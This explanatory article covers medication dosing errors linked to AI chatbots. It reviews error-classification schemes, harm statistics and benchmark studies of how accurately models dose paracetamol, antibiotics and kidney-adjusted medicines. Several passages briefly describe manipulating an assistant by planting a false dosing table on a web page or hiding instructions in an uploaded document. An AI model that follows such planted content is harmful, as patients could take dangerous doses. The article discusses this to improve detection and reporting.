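# Preventing medication dosing errors caused by AI assistants

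## How dosing errors happen and where AI assistants come in

A medication error is a preventable event in prescribing, dispensing, giving or taking a medicine that may cause harm, whether or not harm follows. A man who swallows his wife's blood pressure tablet by mistake has made one, even if he feels nothing. A dosing error is a medication error in the amount, concentration, frequency, duration or rate of change of a medicine. A parent who gives a teaspoon of syrup instead of one millilitre gives about five times the intended dose. Giving too little is also a dosing error, as is stopping a medicine too fast when it needs tapering. Patients, parents and clinicians now ask AI assistants about dosing. These systems answer questions or act for a user, and run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next words. The assistants range from general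 chatbots such as ChatGPT to tools for clinicians and services that renew prescriptions.

### From the prescription to the kitchen

Suppose a 12 kg child needs a syrup at 20 mg per kilogram per dose (the numbers are invented). The doctor multiplies the two and gets 240 mg. The syrup contains 80 mg per millilitre, so the right volume is 3 ml. Any of these numbers can be wrong. If someone enters the weight in pounds, 26 instead of 12, the calculated volume is 6.5 ml. If the pharmacy supplies a syrup of double strength and the parent still gives 3 ml, the child again gets about twice the intended dose.

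Several people can catch an error in the doctor's calculation before the child gets the medicine. The prescriber can look the dose up, and prescribing software may warn if it is out of range. The pharmacist compares the prescription with the patient's age and other medicines and phones the prescriber if something looks odd, though a community pharmacist often does not know the weight or kidney function that the dose depends on. In a hospital, a nurse then checks the medicine against the order before giving it, and a second nurse also checks some drugs. At home, the patient or a parent measures and checks the dose, usually alone, using the label and a measuring spoon.

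The Ontario College of Pharmacists' *2024 AIMS Annual Data Report* calls an error an incident if it reached the patient and a near miss if someone caught it first. For example, people with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, so a pharmacist who reads a prescription for daily methotrexate and phones the surgery before handing it over has turned a dangerous error into a near miss. Pharmacists also grade errors by severity, from no harm to death. Ontario's 2,460 reporting pharmacies filed 11,974 reports of incidents and near misses in 2024, or about five per pharmacy, which can hardly be every error. The College's *2025 AIMS Annual Data Report* lists 11,614 reports, with wrong dose among the most common categories. California made reporting compulsory for errors that occur on or after 1 September 2025, according to the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Semi-Annual Report* (2026).

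It is harder to say which step goes wrong most often. In Minnesota's hospitals and surgery centres, 59% of medication errors arose in prescribing, 35% in giving the medicine and 6% in transcribing the order, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Minnesota hospitals reduce medication errors by 44%*. But the state counted only 14 such errors in 2024, so the split could easily be different in another year. All of these systems also depend on professionals to file the reports, and nobody has that job at home.

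High-alert medicines "bear a heightened risk of causing significant harm when they are used in error", according to the BC Pharmacy Association's *National trends of medication incident reporting*. Insulin is the usual example. *Therapeutic errors involving diabetes medications reported to United States poison centers* covers 157,623 errors outside healthcare facilities, reported from 2000 to 2021, of which 9.9% had a serious outcome. Insulin had the highest rates of both errors and serious outcomes, but ten of the 17 people who died had taken metformin, a common diabetes tablet.

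### The size of the ordinary problem

An adverse drug event is harm to a patient from the use of a medicine, whether or not there was an error. A child who gets hives after the correct dose of an antibiotic has had one. The best-known American figure therefore includes more than errors. According to the CDC's *Medication Safety Basics* (2024, last reviewed 3 December 2026), more than 1.5 million people in the United States go to an emergency department each year with an adverse drug event, and almost 500,000 need a hospital stay. People aged 65 or over make more than 600,000 of the visits. Blood thinners are the most common cause (21%), followed by diabetes medicines (14%) and antibiotics (13%).

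The total does not show how much of that is error. Reactions to antibiotics make up 37% of children's emergency visits for adverse drug events, according to CIDRAP's *Study highlights antibiotic-related ED visits in kids*, and many of those children presumably got the correct dose. The total also depends on what is counted. Daniel Budnitz of the CDC and colleagues estimated 6.1 emergency visits per 1,000 people a year for 2017 to 2019, or about two million visits a year (summarised in HealthDay, 2021). They included harm from non-therapeutic use, which probably explains much of the difference.

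The CDC's *Pediatric Medication Errors in the Community Resulting in Emergency Department Visits* counts only errors in children, and estimates that they led to 57,170 visits from 2019 to 2023, or about 11,400 a year. Overdoses accounted for 93.5% of these visits, and 15.5% of all the visits ended in a hospital admission. In 99% of the visits by children under six, someone else had given the medicine, whereas 90% of those aged 12 to 17 had taken it themselves. So the person who might ask a chatbot about a dose is a parent when the child is under six, but often the patient when the child is a teenager.

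Errors at home show up most clearly in the records of poison centres, the telephone services that advise people after a possible poisoning. America's Poison Centers (2026) counted 2,092,689 human exposures handled by the American centres in 2024. *Therapeutic Medication Errors in the Non-Healthcare Facility Setting Associated with Hospital Admission* (Nuguri, Kistamgari and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that about one in six of these, 361,402, was an unintentional therapeutic error, and that 46 people died. This category includes the wrong medicine, person or route as well as the wrong dose, so it is larger than dosing errors alone. An exposure is also not necessarily a poisoning, and the National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024* shows that two-thirds of exposures of all kinds needed only observation where they happened.

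Nuguri and colleagues studied medication errors that happened outside healthcare facilities and were followed by a hospital admission. They found 115,071 from 2000 to 2024, 96% of them in a residence. More than half had a serious medical outcome, 39% of the patients went to a critical care unit, and 745 died. The most common description was "other incorrect dose" (23.6%), followed by the wrong medicine (16.7%) and the same medicine twice (13.9%). Health professionals made 8.2% of the errors. The researchers consider their total an underestimate because not everyone calls a poison centre.

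In that study, admissions after such errors rose from 7.06 per million people in 2000 to 20.97 in 2024, and reached 55.34 among people over 69. Americans' use of prescription medicines also grew over those years, according to the study. Because the rise in admissions began more than two decades before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a further rise would not by itself be evidence that chatbots were the cause. Among children under six, the rate fell after 2011, from 20.90 to 14.50 per million. Possible reasons given in the study include better dosing devices and the move to a single strength of liquid acetaminophen (paracetamol) for children.

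In 2013, 28.2% of therapeutic errors were accidental double doses, according to the *2013 Annual Report of the American Association of Poison Control Centers*. Another 10,391 cases came from confused units of measure and 5,892 from mistakes with a dispensing cup, and more than half of the cases in each of these two groups involved children aged five or under. An AI assistant has little to do with a parent forgetting that the other parent has already given the medicine, but people do bring chatbots questions about converting milligrams to millilitres and about what to do after a double dose.

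### Where an assistant enters

A patient or parent using a chatbot has the fewest people to catch a mistake. The prescriber and pharmacist have already done their part, and for a medicine bought off a supermarket shelf there may have been neither. The chatbot replaces a call to a pharmacist or poison centre, whose staff would ask about the child's weight, the strength on the bottle and what else the child has had that day. A chatbot may prompt for the same details or answer without them. Either way, nobody else sees the answer before the child swallows the medicine. Hospital software can block a dangerous order outright, a safeguard called a forcing function, but doses given at home don't go through that software.

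A clinician who asks a clinical tool skips only the look-up in a drug reference or the question to a colleague. A pharmacist and, in a hospital, a nurse can still catch a mistake afterwards, but how much protection they give depends on the error. Most pharmacists will notice a tenfold overdose of a familiar drug, but they may not question a dose that would suit an adult with healthy kidneys if they have no way of knowing that the patient's kidneys are failing. If the pharmacist checks the dose with the same assistant the clinician used, the two checks are no longer independent. An anaesthetist who chooses, draws up and injects a drug may have nobody else to check the dose.

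Services that act on prescriptions, such as by renewing them, replace the prescriber's own review. When doctors review a renewal, they can notice that the patient has lost weight, started another medicine or had a worrying blood test. The pharmacist still dispenses the tablets but has little reason to question an unchanged dose, and the patient has good reason to trust a dose that was right last year. The doctor's review remains if the service requires a doctor to approve each renewal and the doctor actually reads what is on the screen.

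### How many people ask, and what ECRI's ranking means

People often ask chatbots about health. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that healthcare makes up more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide, or billions of messages a week. One in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asks a health question each week, and more than 40 million do so every day. By comparison, US poison centres took 285,736 calls for information in all of 2024. In an OpenAI survey described in *OpenAI suggests ChatGPT play doctor* (Bove, 2026), three in five Americans said they had recently used AI for health or healthcare questions. The same month, OpenAI launched a dedicated product, ChatGPT Health. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (Goldman, 2026) presents it as a bid to become a hub for personal health data.

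These figures come from the company's own report, which makes the case for its product, and they cover far more than doses. TechRadar's *OpenAI says 40 million people use ChatGPT for healthcare every day* lists medications among the regular topics, alongside symptoms, treatment options and how to navigate the health system. The figures show that a very large number of people could receive a wrong dose, but they cannot be used to calculate a rate of dosing harm. That would require the number of conversations about a dose and, ideally, the number of people who acted on the answer.

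ECRI, an American nonprofit that tests medical devices and investigates safety incidents, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among health technology hazards for 2026. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, its announcement, says that both clinicians and patients use these tools, although they are not validated for healthcare or regulated as medical devices. According to Healthcare Dive, AI also topped the 2025 list, and weak governance of AI in medical technology came fifth in 2024. ECRI had not published a 2027 list by early December 2026. AI in diagnosis came first on ECRI's separate list of general patient safety concerns, published in March 2026.

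The ranking reflects expert judgement, although people often cite it as a measure of how much harm chatbots do. According to ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026), its staff nominate topics from their investigations, laboratory tests, reading and conversations, and its specialists and outside advisers then choose ten. They weigh severity, frequency, breadth, how hard the problem is to spot, publicity and preventability. Every hazard must be preventable to some degree, but any one of the other criteria can be enough to put a topic on the list, so a hazard could qualify largely because it is in the news. ECRI says its topics are not necessarily the most frequently reported problems or those with the most serious consequences.

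The ranking also has little to do with doses in particular. The examples in ECRI's announcement are wrong diagnoses, needless tests, poor supplies, invented body parts and bad advice on where to place an electrode during surgery. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* reports that ECRI tested only general chatbots and left out health products such as ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians. The ranking is a reasonable warning from people who see many incidents, but it doesn't show how often dosing harm occurs. In August, ECRI (2026) widened its problem reporting network to include AI errors and called for more data on them.

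### Mistaken and manipulated assistants

ECRI's warning concerns assistants that give a wrong dose by mistake, without anyone causing it deliberately. The model predicts a plausible number that is wrong, or that is right for a different strength of syrup. Someone can also manipulate an assistant into giving a wrong dose by altering its instructions, sources or training data, for example by planting a false dosing table on a web page it reads. A parent may see the same confident sentence in both cases, but mistakes and manipulation are different problems to prevent. Asking an assistant a thousand ordinary dosing questions gives a fair idea of how often it is mistaken, but very little information about manipulation, because an attacker can choose which medicine to target and when, and leave every other answer correct.

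## How medication errors are classified, and where AI advice fits

Hospitals, regulators and researchers use different schemes to classify medication errors because they have different purposes. Hospitals mostly want to know how much harm an error did. Drug regulators want similar cases to have the same code so that their staff can find them all in a very large database. Most of these schemes are decades older than ChatGPT, but AI advice fits into some of them fairly well.

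A hypothetical case can illustrate all of them. A parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 10 kg. At 15 mg/kg, the child needs 150 mg. The chatbot says to give 4.7 ml, which is right for a common syrup that contains 32 mg/ml. But the parent has concentrated drops that contain 100 mg/ml, and the chatbot did not ask which product they had. The parent gives 4.7 ml of the drops, so the child gets 470 mg, about three times the intended dose.

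Four such doses in a day total 1,880 mg, or 188 mg/kg. American instructions for children's paracetamol typically allow up to five doses in 24 hours, which at 15 mg/kg per dose is a daily maximum of 75 mg/kg. The child would therefore get about two and a half times that maximum. Paracetamol damages the liver in overdose, and several days at this level could be dangerous.

### How much harm followed

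The best-known scale of severity comes from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, an American body usually known as NCC MERP. The council saw the need for a standard scale in 1996 and last revised its index in October 2022, and NCC MERP encourages all healthcare settings to use it. The current index, from NCC MERP (2022), has nine categories:

| Category | Meaning | The paracetamol case |
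|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | The chatbot gives a volume without a strength, but nobody acts on it |
| B | An error that did not reach the patient | The parent draws up 4.7 ml, reads the bottle and stops |
| C | An error that reached the patient without harm | The child gets one dose of 470 mg and stays well |
| D | An error that reached the patient and required monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or intervention to prevent it | A hospital runs blood tests and gives an antidote as a precaution |
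| E | Temporary harm that required intervention | The child has a mild liver injury and needs treatment, but no hospital stay |
| F | Temporary harm with a new or longer hospital stay | The liver recovers after a week in hospital |
| G | Permanent harm | The child has lasting damage |
| H | An error that required intervention to sustain life | The child needs a ventilator |
| I | Death | The child dies of liver failure |

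Categories E, F, G and I require only that the error "may have contributed to" the outcome. This suits AI advice, because often no one will be able to prove that the patient would have been fine without the advice. The index also counts an omission as an error that reaches the patient. If a chatbot wrongly tells a parent to skip a child's antibiotic dose and the parent does so, the error is at least category C.

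The same answer, "4.7 ml", can end up in any of the nine categories, depending on who notices and how the child reacts. The index is therefore useful for deciding which cases to investigate first, but poor for comparing assistants. A tenfold overdose that a pharmacist stops falls in category B, while a much smaller error in a frail patient may fall in category F. Wrong answers that nobody acts on belong in category A at most, and hardly anyone will report them.

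### What went wrong

NCC MERP has a separate taxonomy for describing what happened and why. It dates from March 1999 and, according to the council, has eight major categories: patient information, error event, patient outcome, product information, personnel involved, type of error, causes, and contributing factors. According to PowerPak's *The Utility of Root Cause Analysis and Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2018), the council's definition of a medication error covers medicines in the control of a patient or consumer as well as a professional, so it includes errors people make at home.

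The type of error is usually the easiest part to fill in. In an old set of reports to the US Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for medicines, 27% of errors were omissions and 21% were an improper dose or quantity, according to Relias Media's *Medication errors*. Other types included an extra dose, the wrong patient and the wrong route. The paracetamol case is an improper dose. The chatbot's answer belongs under causes or contributing factors, next to the parent's failure to check the strength on the bottle, because a chatbot is not one of the "personnel".

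There is some reason to build on this taxonomy rather than start a new one for AI. *Comparing the usability and reliability ...* (Taib, McIntosh and Caponecchia, 2012) found that people classified medication errors more reliably with it than with a general taxonomy of patient safety events. A scheme for AI incidents of every kind might well be less reliable for medication errors too.

James Reason, a British psychologist, sorted errors by what the person intended. In a slip or a lapse, the plan is right, but the person carries it out wrongly. Williams, in *Medication errors*, gives the example of a slip in which a prescriber writes "chlorpropamide", a diabetes drug, instead of "chlorpromazine", an antipsychotic. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as giving a drug to a patient with a known allergy to it. In a mistake, the person does what they planned, but the plan is wrong. A violation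 is a deliberate departure from a rule, as when a nurse skips the second check because the ward is busy.

The parent in the paracetamol case made a mistake in Reason's sense, because they planned to give 4.7 ml and did so. Misreading the answer as 7.4 ml would have been a slip, and forgetting an earlier dose would have been a lapse. Different checks catch these errors. Measuring the dose again will catch a slip, but when the chatbot's answer is wrong, comparing the syringe with it will only confirm the wrong volume. To catch the mistake, the parent needs a source independent of the chatbot, such as the dosing table on the box.

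The chatbot's part is harder to classify. Reason's classes depend on a person's intentions, and investigators have no comparable plan to check a language model's output against. It seems better to classify what the parent did and record the chatbot's answer as a cause. Manipulation is also hard to place in these classes. Reason separated sabotage, in which someone intends to do damage, from ordinary violations. Planting a false dosing table on a web page is closer to sabotage, though a parent who follows the table has still only made a mistake.

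### The codes that regulators search

Drug companies and regulators exchange reports of harm using MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. Patients and clinicians describe what happened in their own words, and a coder at a company or agency then picks the matching "lowest level term" from the most specific of MedDRA's five levels. Each lowest level term belongs to a broader "preferred term", which analysts use to find and count cases.

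The European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Good practice guide on recording, coding, reporting and assessment of medication errors* (2015) has a worked example close to the paracetamol case. An infant gets too much of a fever medicine by infusion because someone confused milligrams with millilitres. The codes are "drug administration error" and "accidental overdose". MedDRA had no code for the confusion of units, so EMA tells the coder to describe it in the free-text narrative. In the paracetamol case, the coder would probably describe the chatbot's role there too, if the parent mentioned it.

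EMA also tells coders not to infer a medication error unless the person reporting clearly describes one. An overdose isn't enough, because MedDRA defines it only as more than the maximum recommended dose, which someone may take on purpose. If a hospital doctor reports liver injury in a child who had 188 mg/kg of paracetamol a day, but doesn't explain why the dose was so high, the correct codes are overdose and liver injury, with no medication error term.

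A newer report format also lets the sender flag a medicine with the number 7, for medication error. The sender may do this even when an error is only suspected. The flag could help identify some of these cases, but only if the sender thinks to use it.

Coders often choose inadequate codes even when the report is clear. In *Quality of MedDRA Coding in a Sample of COVID-19 Vaccine Medication Error Data*, Kralova, Wilson and colleagues (2023) checked 1,500 error descriptions from the World Health Organization's global database of reports. They could not assess 518 of them, mostly because the description was missing or unclear. The codes were inadequate for 499 of the remaining 982 and adequate for the other 483, or 32% of the whole sample.

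Many of the bad codes were too vague. In one report, staff had used an expired vaccine, and the coder had entered "vaccination error" although MedDRA has a term for expired vaccines. Errors in a mass vaccination campaign are not typical of dosing errors at home, but Kralova and colleagues found the same vagueness in EMA's own database. By March 2021, "medication error", with no further detail, was the seventh most common preferred term there for errors and related problems. It had been used 20,494 times, compared with 14,513 for "accidental overdose".

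### When someone follows wrong advice on purpose

European rules distinguish medication errors from misuse by intention. EMA defines a medication error as an unintended failure in drug treatment that harms the patient or could do so. Misuse means that a patient intentionally and inappropriately uses a medicine in a way that departs from its authorised product information. If the patient departs from it because they misunderstood the instructions, that is an error. If a health professional intentionally departs from it for a medical purpose, that is off-label use. A table from MedDRA's guidance, reproduced by the German industry association Pharma Deutschland, makes the same distinctions.

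These definitions are awkward to apply when the instructions come from a chatbot. Suppose a man with back pain asks a chatbot how many painkillers he can take in a day. The limit on the packet leaflet is six tablets, but the chatbot's answer is eight, and he takes eight. He intended to take eight tablets but did not intend to take too many.

EMA doesn't discuss this case, but it classifies a similar one by what the doctor knew. Prescribing a medicine that the product information rules out for the patient is an error if the doctor didn't know that, and off-label use if the doctor did. By the same logic, the man's case is an error if he never read the leaflet, but looks like misuse if he read it and trusted the chatbot instead, even though the advice and the overdose are the same.

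This is a problem for anyone who studies chatbots, because the count of errors leaves out answers that persuade people to ignore the leaflet, which are arguably worse than the ones it includes, which merely fill a gap in people's knowledge. The same problem arises when patients stop treatment early. EMA suggests that a patient who stops an antibiotic because they feel better may count as a case of misuse. A patient who stops because a chatbot wrongly told them the course was long enough has made an error, but the report may record only that they stopped.

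The choice of code then decides who can find the case. MedDRA keeps off-label use and intentional misuse in one group, and certain overdoses and underdoses in another, as EMA showed in a preview of the dictionary's hierarchy. Both are separate from the main group of medication errors. Here is how four versions of these stories would probably fare:

| What the report says | Likely codes | Does a search for medication errors find it? |
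|---|---|---|
| A parent gave too much because they did not realise the drops were stronger | Accidental overdose and an error term | Yes |
| A man knew the limit and followed a chatbot instead | Intentional misuse | No, unless the search includes misuse |
| A man took too many tablets, and nobody knows whether he knew the limit | A general term for a product use issue | Only in a broad search, among many unrelated reports |
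| A child had liver injury after a high dose, with no explanation | Overdose and liver injury | No |

Even a search that found all four would not show which ones involved a chatbot. An analyst would have to search the narratives for words such as "ChatGPT", and would miss the many patients who will write "I looked it up online" instead.

### Codes for AI

Medical device regulators have codes for AI problems. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) maintains a shared terminology for problems with devices, and IMDRF (2026) includes an AI case in its guide for companies and healthcare providers. In that case, software for reading chest X-rays failed to flag pneumonia in a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who ended up in intensive care. An investigation found that the training data contained too few older patients with other illnesses. The case is coded C1010, for an AI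 training or validation problem, and D19, for a cause traced to the AI training or validation process.

These codes would help only a little with dosing advice. They belong to a scheme for medical devices, and general chatbots are not regulated as medical devices, as ECRI noted in its warning. The codes also record the findings and conclusions of an investigation. A parent cannot know whether a wrong answer came from poor training, and even the company may struggle to tell. If the chatbot copied a false dosing table from a web page, its training and validation may have been sound.

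The device scheme also has a code for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". IMDRF's example is a patient who put too much weight on a leg after surgery, against the surgeon's advice, and broke the metal plate in it. A company whose terms tell users not to rely on its chatbot for medical advice could describe many dosing cases the same way, though by using this code it would concede that it could have foreseen the misuse.

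IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update* (2026) announced a mapping from its codes for device problems to MedDRA, the terminology used for medicines. The mapping covers only the annex that describes what the device did wrong, such as giving a false negative result. It leaves out the two AI codes, which are in the annexes for findings and conclusions.

For medicines, the closest heading to AI advice in EMA's 2015 guide is "IT software issues", one of the contributing factors outside the control of the patient or professional. This broad heading would cover both a chatbot and a crashed pharmacy computer. The guide predates today's chatbots, and MedDRA has changed many times since, so the guide isn't evidence of what MedDRA contains now.

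Experience with hospital software suggests that a heading alone won't be enough. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* analysed medication error reports from hospitals where doctors order medicines by computer. The ordering system had contributed to the error in 171 cases and might have prevented it in another 1,137. The reports varied so much in format and quality that the researchers could assign a cause in only 403 cases, or 31%. A parent using a chatbot can't examine the system behind it as those hospitals could examine theirs.

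### Scoring failures before they happen

In root cause analysis, investigators start from an incident and ask "why" repeatedly until the underlying causes are clear. Hospitals and drug companies also try to find errors before anything has gone wrong, using failure mode and effects analysis. EMA notes that companies can use this method while developing a medicine to find problems with the name, label or packaging.

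A team lists the ways in which each step could fail. It then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and detectability, usually from 1 to 10, with 10 for the failures that are hardest to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number of up to 1,000, and the team normally starts with the highest. The scores below are invented, for one mistaken and one manipulated assistant:

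| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a parent a volume of paracetamol without asking for the strength | 7 | 6 | 8 | 336 |
| A false table on a web page leads a chatbot to advise methotrexate daily instead of weekly | 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 |

The detectability score depends on the setting as much as on the assistant. The paracetamol failure gets an 8 at home because nobody else checks the dose. In a hospital, where a pharmacist and a nurse would both see the order, a 3 might be fairer, which would lower the product from 336 to 126.

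The method's weakness is that these scores are subjective. If someone rates the likelihood of a planted dosing table as 4 instead of 2, the methotrexate failure scores 360 and ranks above the paracetamol one. People who disagree about the rating have no data to settle it. Likelihood scores are especially doubtful for manipulation, because an attack that has never happened can affect thousands of conversations on the day someone tries it.

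Multiplying the scores is also hard to justify, since a severity of 10 is not simply twice as bad as a 5. A chatbot that constantly rounds doses slightly wrong might score 3 for severity, 10 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection. The product is 240, so this minor error would rank above one that can kill. The exercise is still useful for listing failures and finding where the team disagrees, but reading the products as measurements of risk would be a mistake.

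### What a report would need to record

None of these schemes needs replacing for AI advice. Existing codes can describe the dose, the medicine and the harm. What they lack is a reliable place for the conversation, and five extra fields would cover most of it:

- The assistant and its version, with the date and time. The same product name can cover several models, and companies update them often. If the version isn't visible, the date and time may let the company work it out.
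- The question, word for word, including any photo or file. If the parent wrote "drops, 100 mg/ml", the chatbot got the calculation wrong. If the parent mentioned only the child's weight, the chatbot failed to ask for the strength. These failures need different fixes.
- The answer, also word for word. A screenshot is better than a summary, because asking again the next day may produce a different answer.
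- Whether the user acted on the answer, and how. This should include the product, its strength, the amount and the number of doses, because "4.7 ml" says little without the bottle. It should also say whether the user knew that the label gave a different limit, which would help to settle whether the case is error or misuse.
- Any sign of manipulation, such as an unfamiliar website among the assistant's sources, or an uploaded document with instructions hidden in it.

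A parent with a sick child will not fill in all of this, and a long form would probably mean fewer reports. EMA already expects companies and regulators to ask the reporter for missing details, so the first form could just ask whether an AI assistant was involved and request a screenshot. The conversation may contain names and other private details, which someone would have to remove before sharing it.

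The manipulation field will usually be blank, but it becomes more useful when investigators can compare reports. If three families in different cities report the same wrong dose, and all three AI answers cite the same web page, investigators should check that page.

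## Tests of how often assistants get doses wrong

In controlled tests, researchers ask an assistant dosing questions, compare its answers with a reference standard such as the drug's label, and count the wrong ones. These tests can find wrong answers before anyone takes a dose, whereas reports of harm depend on someone noticing an error and writing it down. In the tests described here, nobody tried to mislead the assistant.

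The measured rate of dangerous answers depends on how they are counted. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, clinicians checked four 2023 models' answers to seven cases for potentially life-threatening recommendations, giving 49 ratings per model. For GPT-3.5, at least one clinician found such a recommendation in all seven cases (100%), but only 19 of the 49 ratings (39%) reported one. By individual ratings, GPT-4 did best at 16% and Claude 2 worst at 57%. Newer models have long since replaced all four, so these figures are mostly of historical interest.

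### Taking another dose at home

In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 230 questions of the kind people ask at home about adult doses of paracetamol and ibuprofen. Of these questions, 145 came from Reddit. The correct answer to each was "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", and "ambiguous" mostly meant that the question left out essential information. Two people independently labelled the questions using the dosing rules on American product labels, and they agreed on 222 of them.

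One user asked about taking 1,500 mg of paracetamol at once. The answer is no, because the limit for a single dose is 1,000 mg. Another asked about taking a second 500 mg because the first hadn't worked well enough, but didn't say when they took the first, so the question is ambiguous. Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted.

| Model | Correct answers | Prohibited doses approved | Ambiguous questions recognised |
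|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6% | 36.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.8% | 24.6% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |

The accuracy scores in the first column look very low, since a program that always answered "no" would get 49.6%, but they reveal little about safety. GPT-5.6-terra, the newest of the eight models, gave 104 wrong answers, and only 17 of them approved a prohibited dose. Most of its other wrong answers erred towards caution, for instance by treating a clearly prohibited dose as unclear. GPT-4o-mini had almost the same accuracy but approved 55 of the 114 prohibited doses.

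A false approval isn't always dangerous. The rules follow each product's label, and Extra Strength Tylenol, an American paracetamol brand, has a labelled limit of 3,000 mg a day, although the general adult maximum is 4,000 mg. A model that approves 3,500 mg a day has broken the rule, but a healthy adult would probably come to no harm. GPT-4o-mini's approval of 2,000 mg at once, twice a day, is more worrying. It had checked the daily total but ignored the limit on a single dose.

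Because OpenAI's three models answered the same questions, their results are some of the clearest evidence of progress. False approvals fell from 48% with GPT-4o-mini to 23% with GPT-5.4-mini and 15% with GPT-5.6-terra. The newer models were also far better at recognising ambiguous questions.

### Doses for failing kidneys

The kidneys clear many medicines from the body, so normal doses can build up to a toxic level in patients whose kidneys work poorly. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche, 2026) tested four chatbots on the discharge medicines of 100 patients from a German geriatric hospital. The chatbots were ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Microsoft Copilot, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Scite, a tool for searching research papers. The researchers gave each chatbot every patient's medicines and kidney function, and asked whether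 any dose needed changing. They asked in German and English, then repeated the questions eight days later, which produced 1,600 answers.

A pharmacist scored the answers against a German dosing database and the official product information. Scores ranged from −19.0% to 95.2%. ChatGPT did best, with a median of 76.2% in English, and Gemini did worst, with a median of 42.9% in German. Only eight of the 21 available points were for correct and accurate doses. Another eight were for citing suitable references, so a chatbot could get every dose right and still lose more than a third of the points by citing nothing.

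Answers got worse as kidney function fell. The correlation was weak but statistically significant for three of the four chatbots, from −0.215 for ChatGPT to −0.357 for Scite. One likely reason is that "no change" is usually the right answer when the kidneys work well, so a chatbot that always gives that answer will score well on those patients and worse on sicker ones. Scores also tended to fall as medication lists grew, but the correlation was significant only for Scite. Only eight of the 100 patients had severely reduced kidney function and none had kidney failure, so the study provides the least evidence about the patients at greatest risk.

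Barbonus and colleagues also rated how much harm each answer could do if a doctor followed it. The median rating was no harm, and the average was mild harm for the patients with severely reduced kidney function. But an average doesn't show what share of the answers was dangerous, because many slightly harmful answers and a few very harmful ones can produce the same number. The pharmacist also knew which chatbot had given each answer, and this could have biased the scores.

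All of these answers date from October 2024, and the models that gave them are now old. The version of ChatGPT used is also uncertain, because the one the researchers list is dated 20 November 2024, three weeks after they finished asking their questions.

In *User Beware* (2026), Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues tested newer assistants on much harder cases. Between July and September 2025, six investigators asked six assistants for antibiotic doses for three invented patients with acute kidney injury. One was an adult, and the other two were children on continuous dialysis, a slow form used in intensive care. The investigators compared the answers with the correct doses, which they had agreed on beforehand from the research literature, and with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use. Each investigator then put the same questions to one assistant three times to see how much the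 answers varied.

| Assistant | Agreement with the literature | Agreement with Lexicomp | Average variation in daily dose on repeating the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94% | 72% | 50% |
| Copilot | 69% | 69% | 126% |
| Claude | 69% | 28% | 108% |
| Perplexity | 69% | 64% | 263% |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 42% | 469% |
| Gemini | 28% | 6% | 248% |

The last column gives the variation as a percentage of the lowest dose. For ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-5 at the time, the highest daily dose was on average nearly six times the lowest. In the most extreme case in the study, the variation was 1,000%, meaning that the highest dose given in answer to a question was 11 times the lowest given for the same question.

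The two reference standards don't always agree either. Claude's score drops from 69% to 28% when the same answers are graded against Lexicomp. Experts often recommend a range of doses for patients like these, so some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible, although an elevenfold range is too wide to justify.

OpenEvidence did best in that test, but a high score on three cases doesn't guarantee accuracy on others. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW School of Pharmacy, 2026) describes a University of Wisconsin–Madison study in which OpenEvidence gave a dangerously high dose and misread research.

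A chatbot built only to advise on antibiotics also did worse in complex cases, particularly those with kidney impairment. EMJ's *AI Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Clinical Promise* reports that it attempted 93% of 200 simulated cases. Of those answers, 87% were fully correct, 8% partially correct and 5% (about nine) incorrect. A clinician would want to know how many of the incorrect answers were for patients with kidney impairment.

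### Children, potassium and stopping in time

Children's doses usually depend on weight, so an assistant has one more number to get right. An earlier study found GPT-4o 100% accurate at suggesting children's doses. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* then tested it on finding errors in 60 children's prescriptions, and it was 76.7% accurate in English. The two results are compatible because finding an error is a different task from suggesting a dose, and the prescriptions also contained wrong choices of drug. But a perfect score on one set of questions is a poor predictor of the score on another. The paper also tested GPT-5, Copilot and Gemini, and all four assistants were right in both test languages on only 23 of the 60 prescriptions.

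Arithmetic is becoming a smaller part of the problem, at least for the best models. *MedPhysBench* (November 2026) tested twelve models on radiotherapy calculations. These are for doses of radiation, not medicines, but they similarly involve converting units, applying corrections and multiplying. When the question supplied every input, four models made almost no errors, though three of those they did make were tenfold. A tenfold error in an insulin dose can kill, so even these models may need a second check. The benchmark also leaves out calculations whose inputs someone must first find in a patient's record, and in a hospital, much of the difficulty is in finding them.

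Potassium is a high-alert medicine because even a small dosing error can cause a fatal heart rhythm. *Don't stop the heart*, a preprint on how well language models dose potassium, criticises an earlier benchmark, MedAgentBench, for testing potassium dosing with a single rule. A model can pass such a test by applying one formula, but a doctor treating a real patient would also want to know how well the kidneys work and which other medicines raise potassium.

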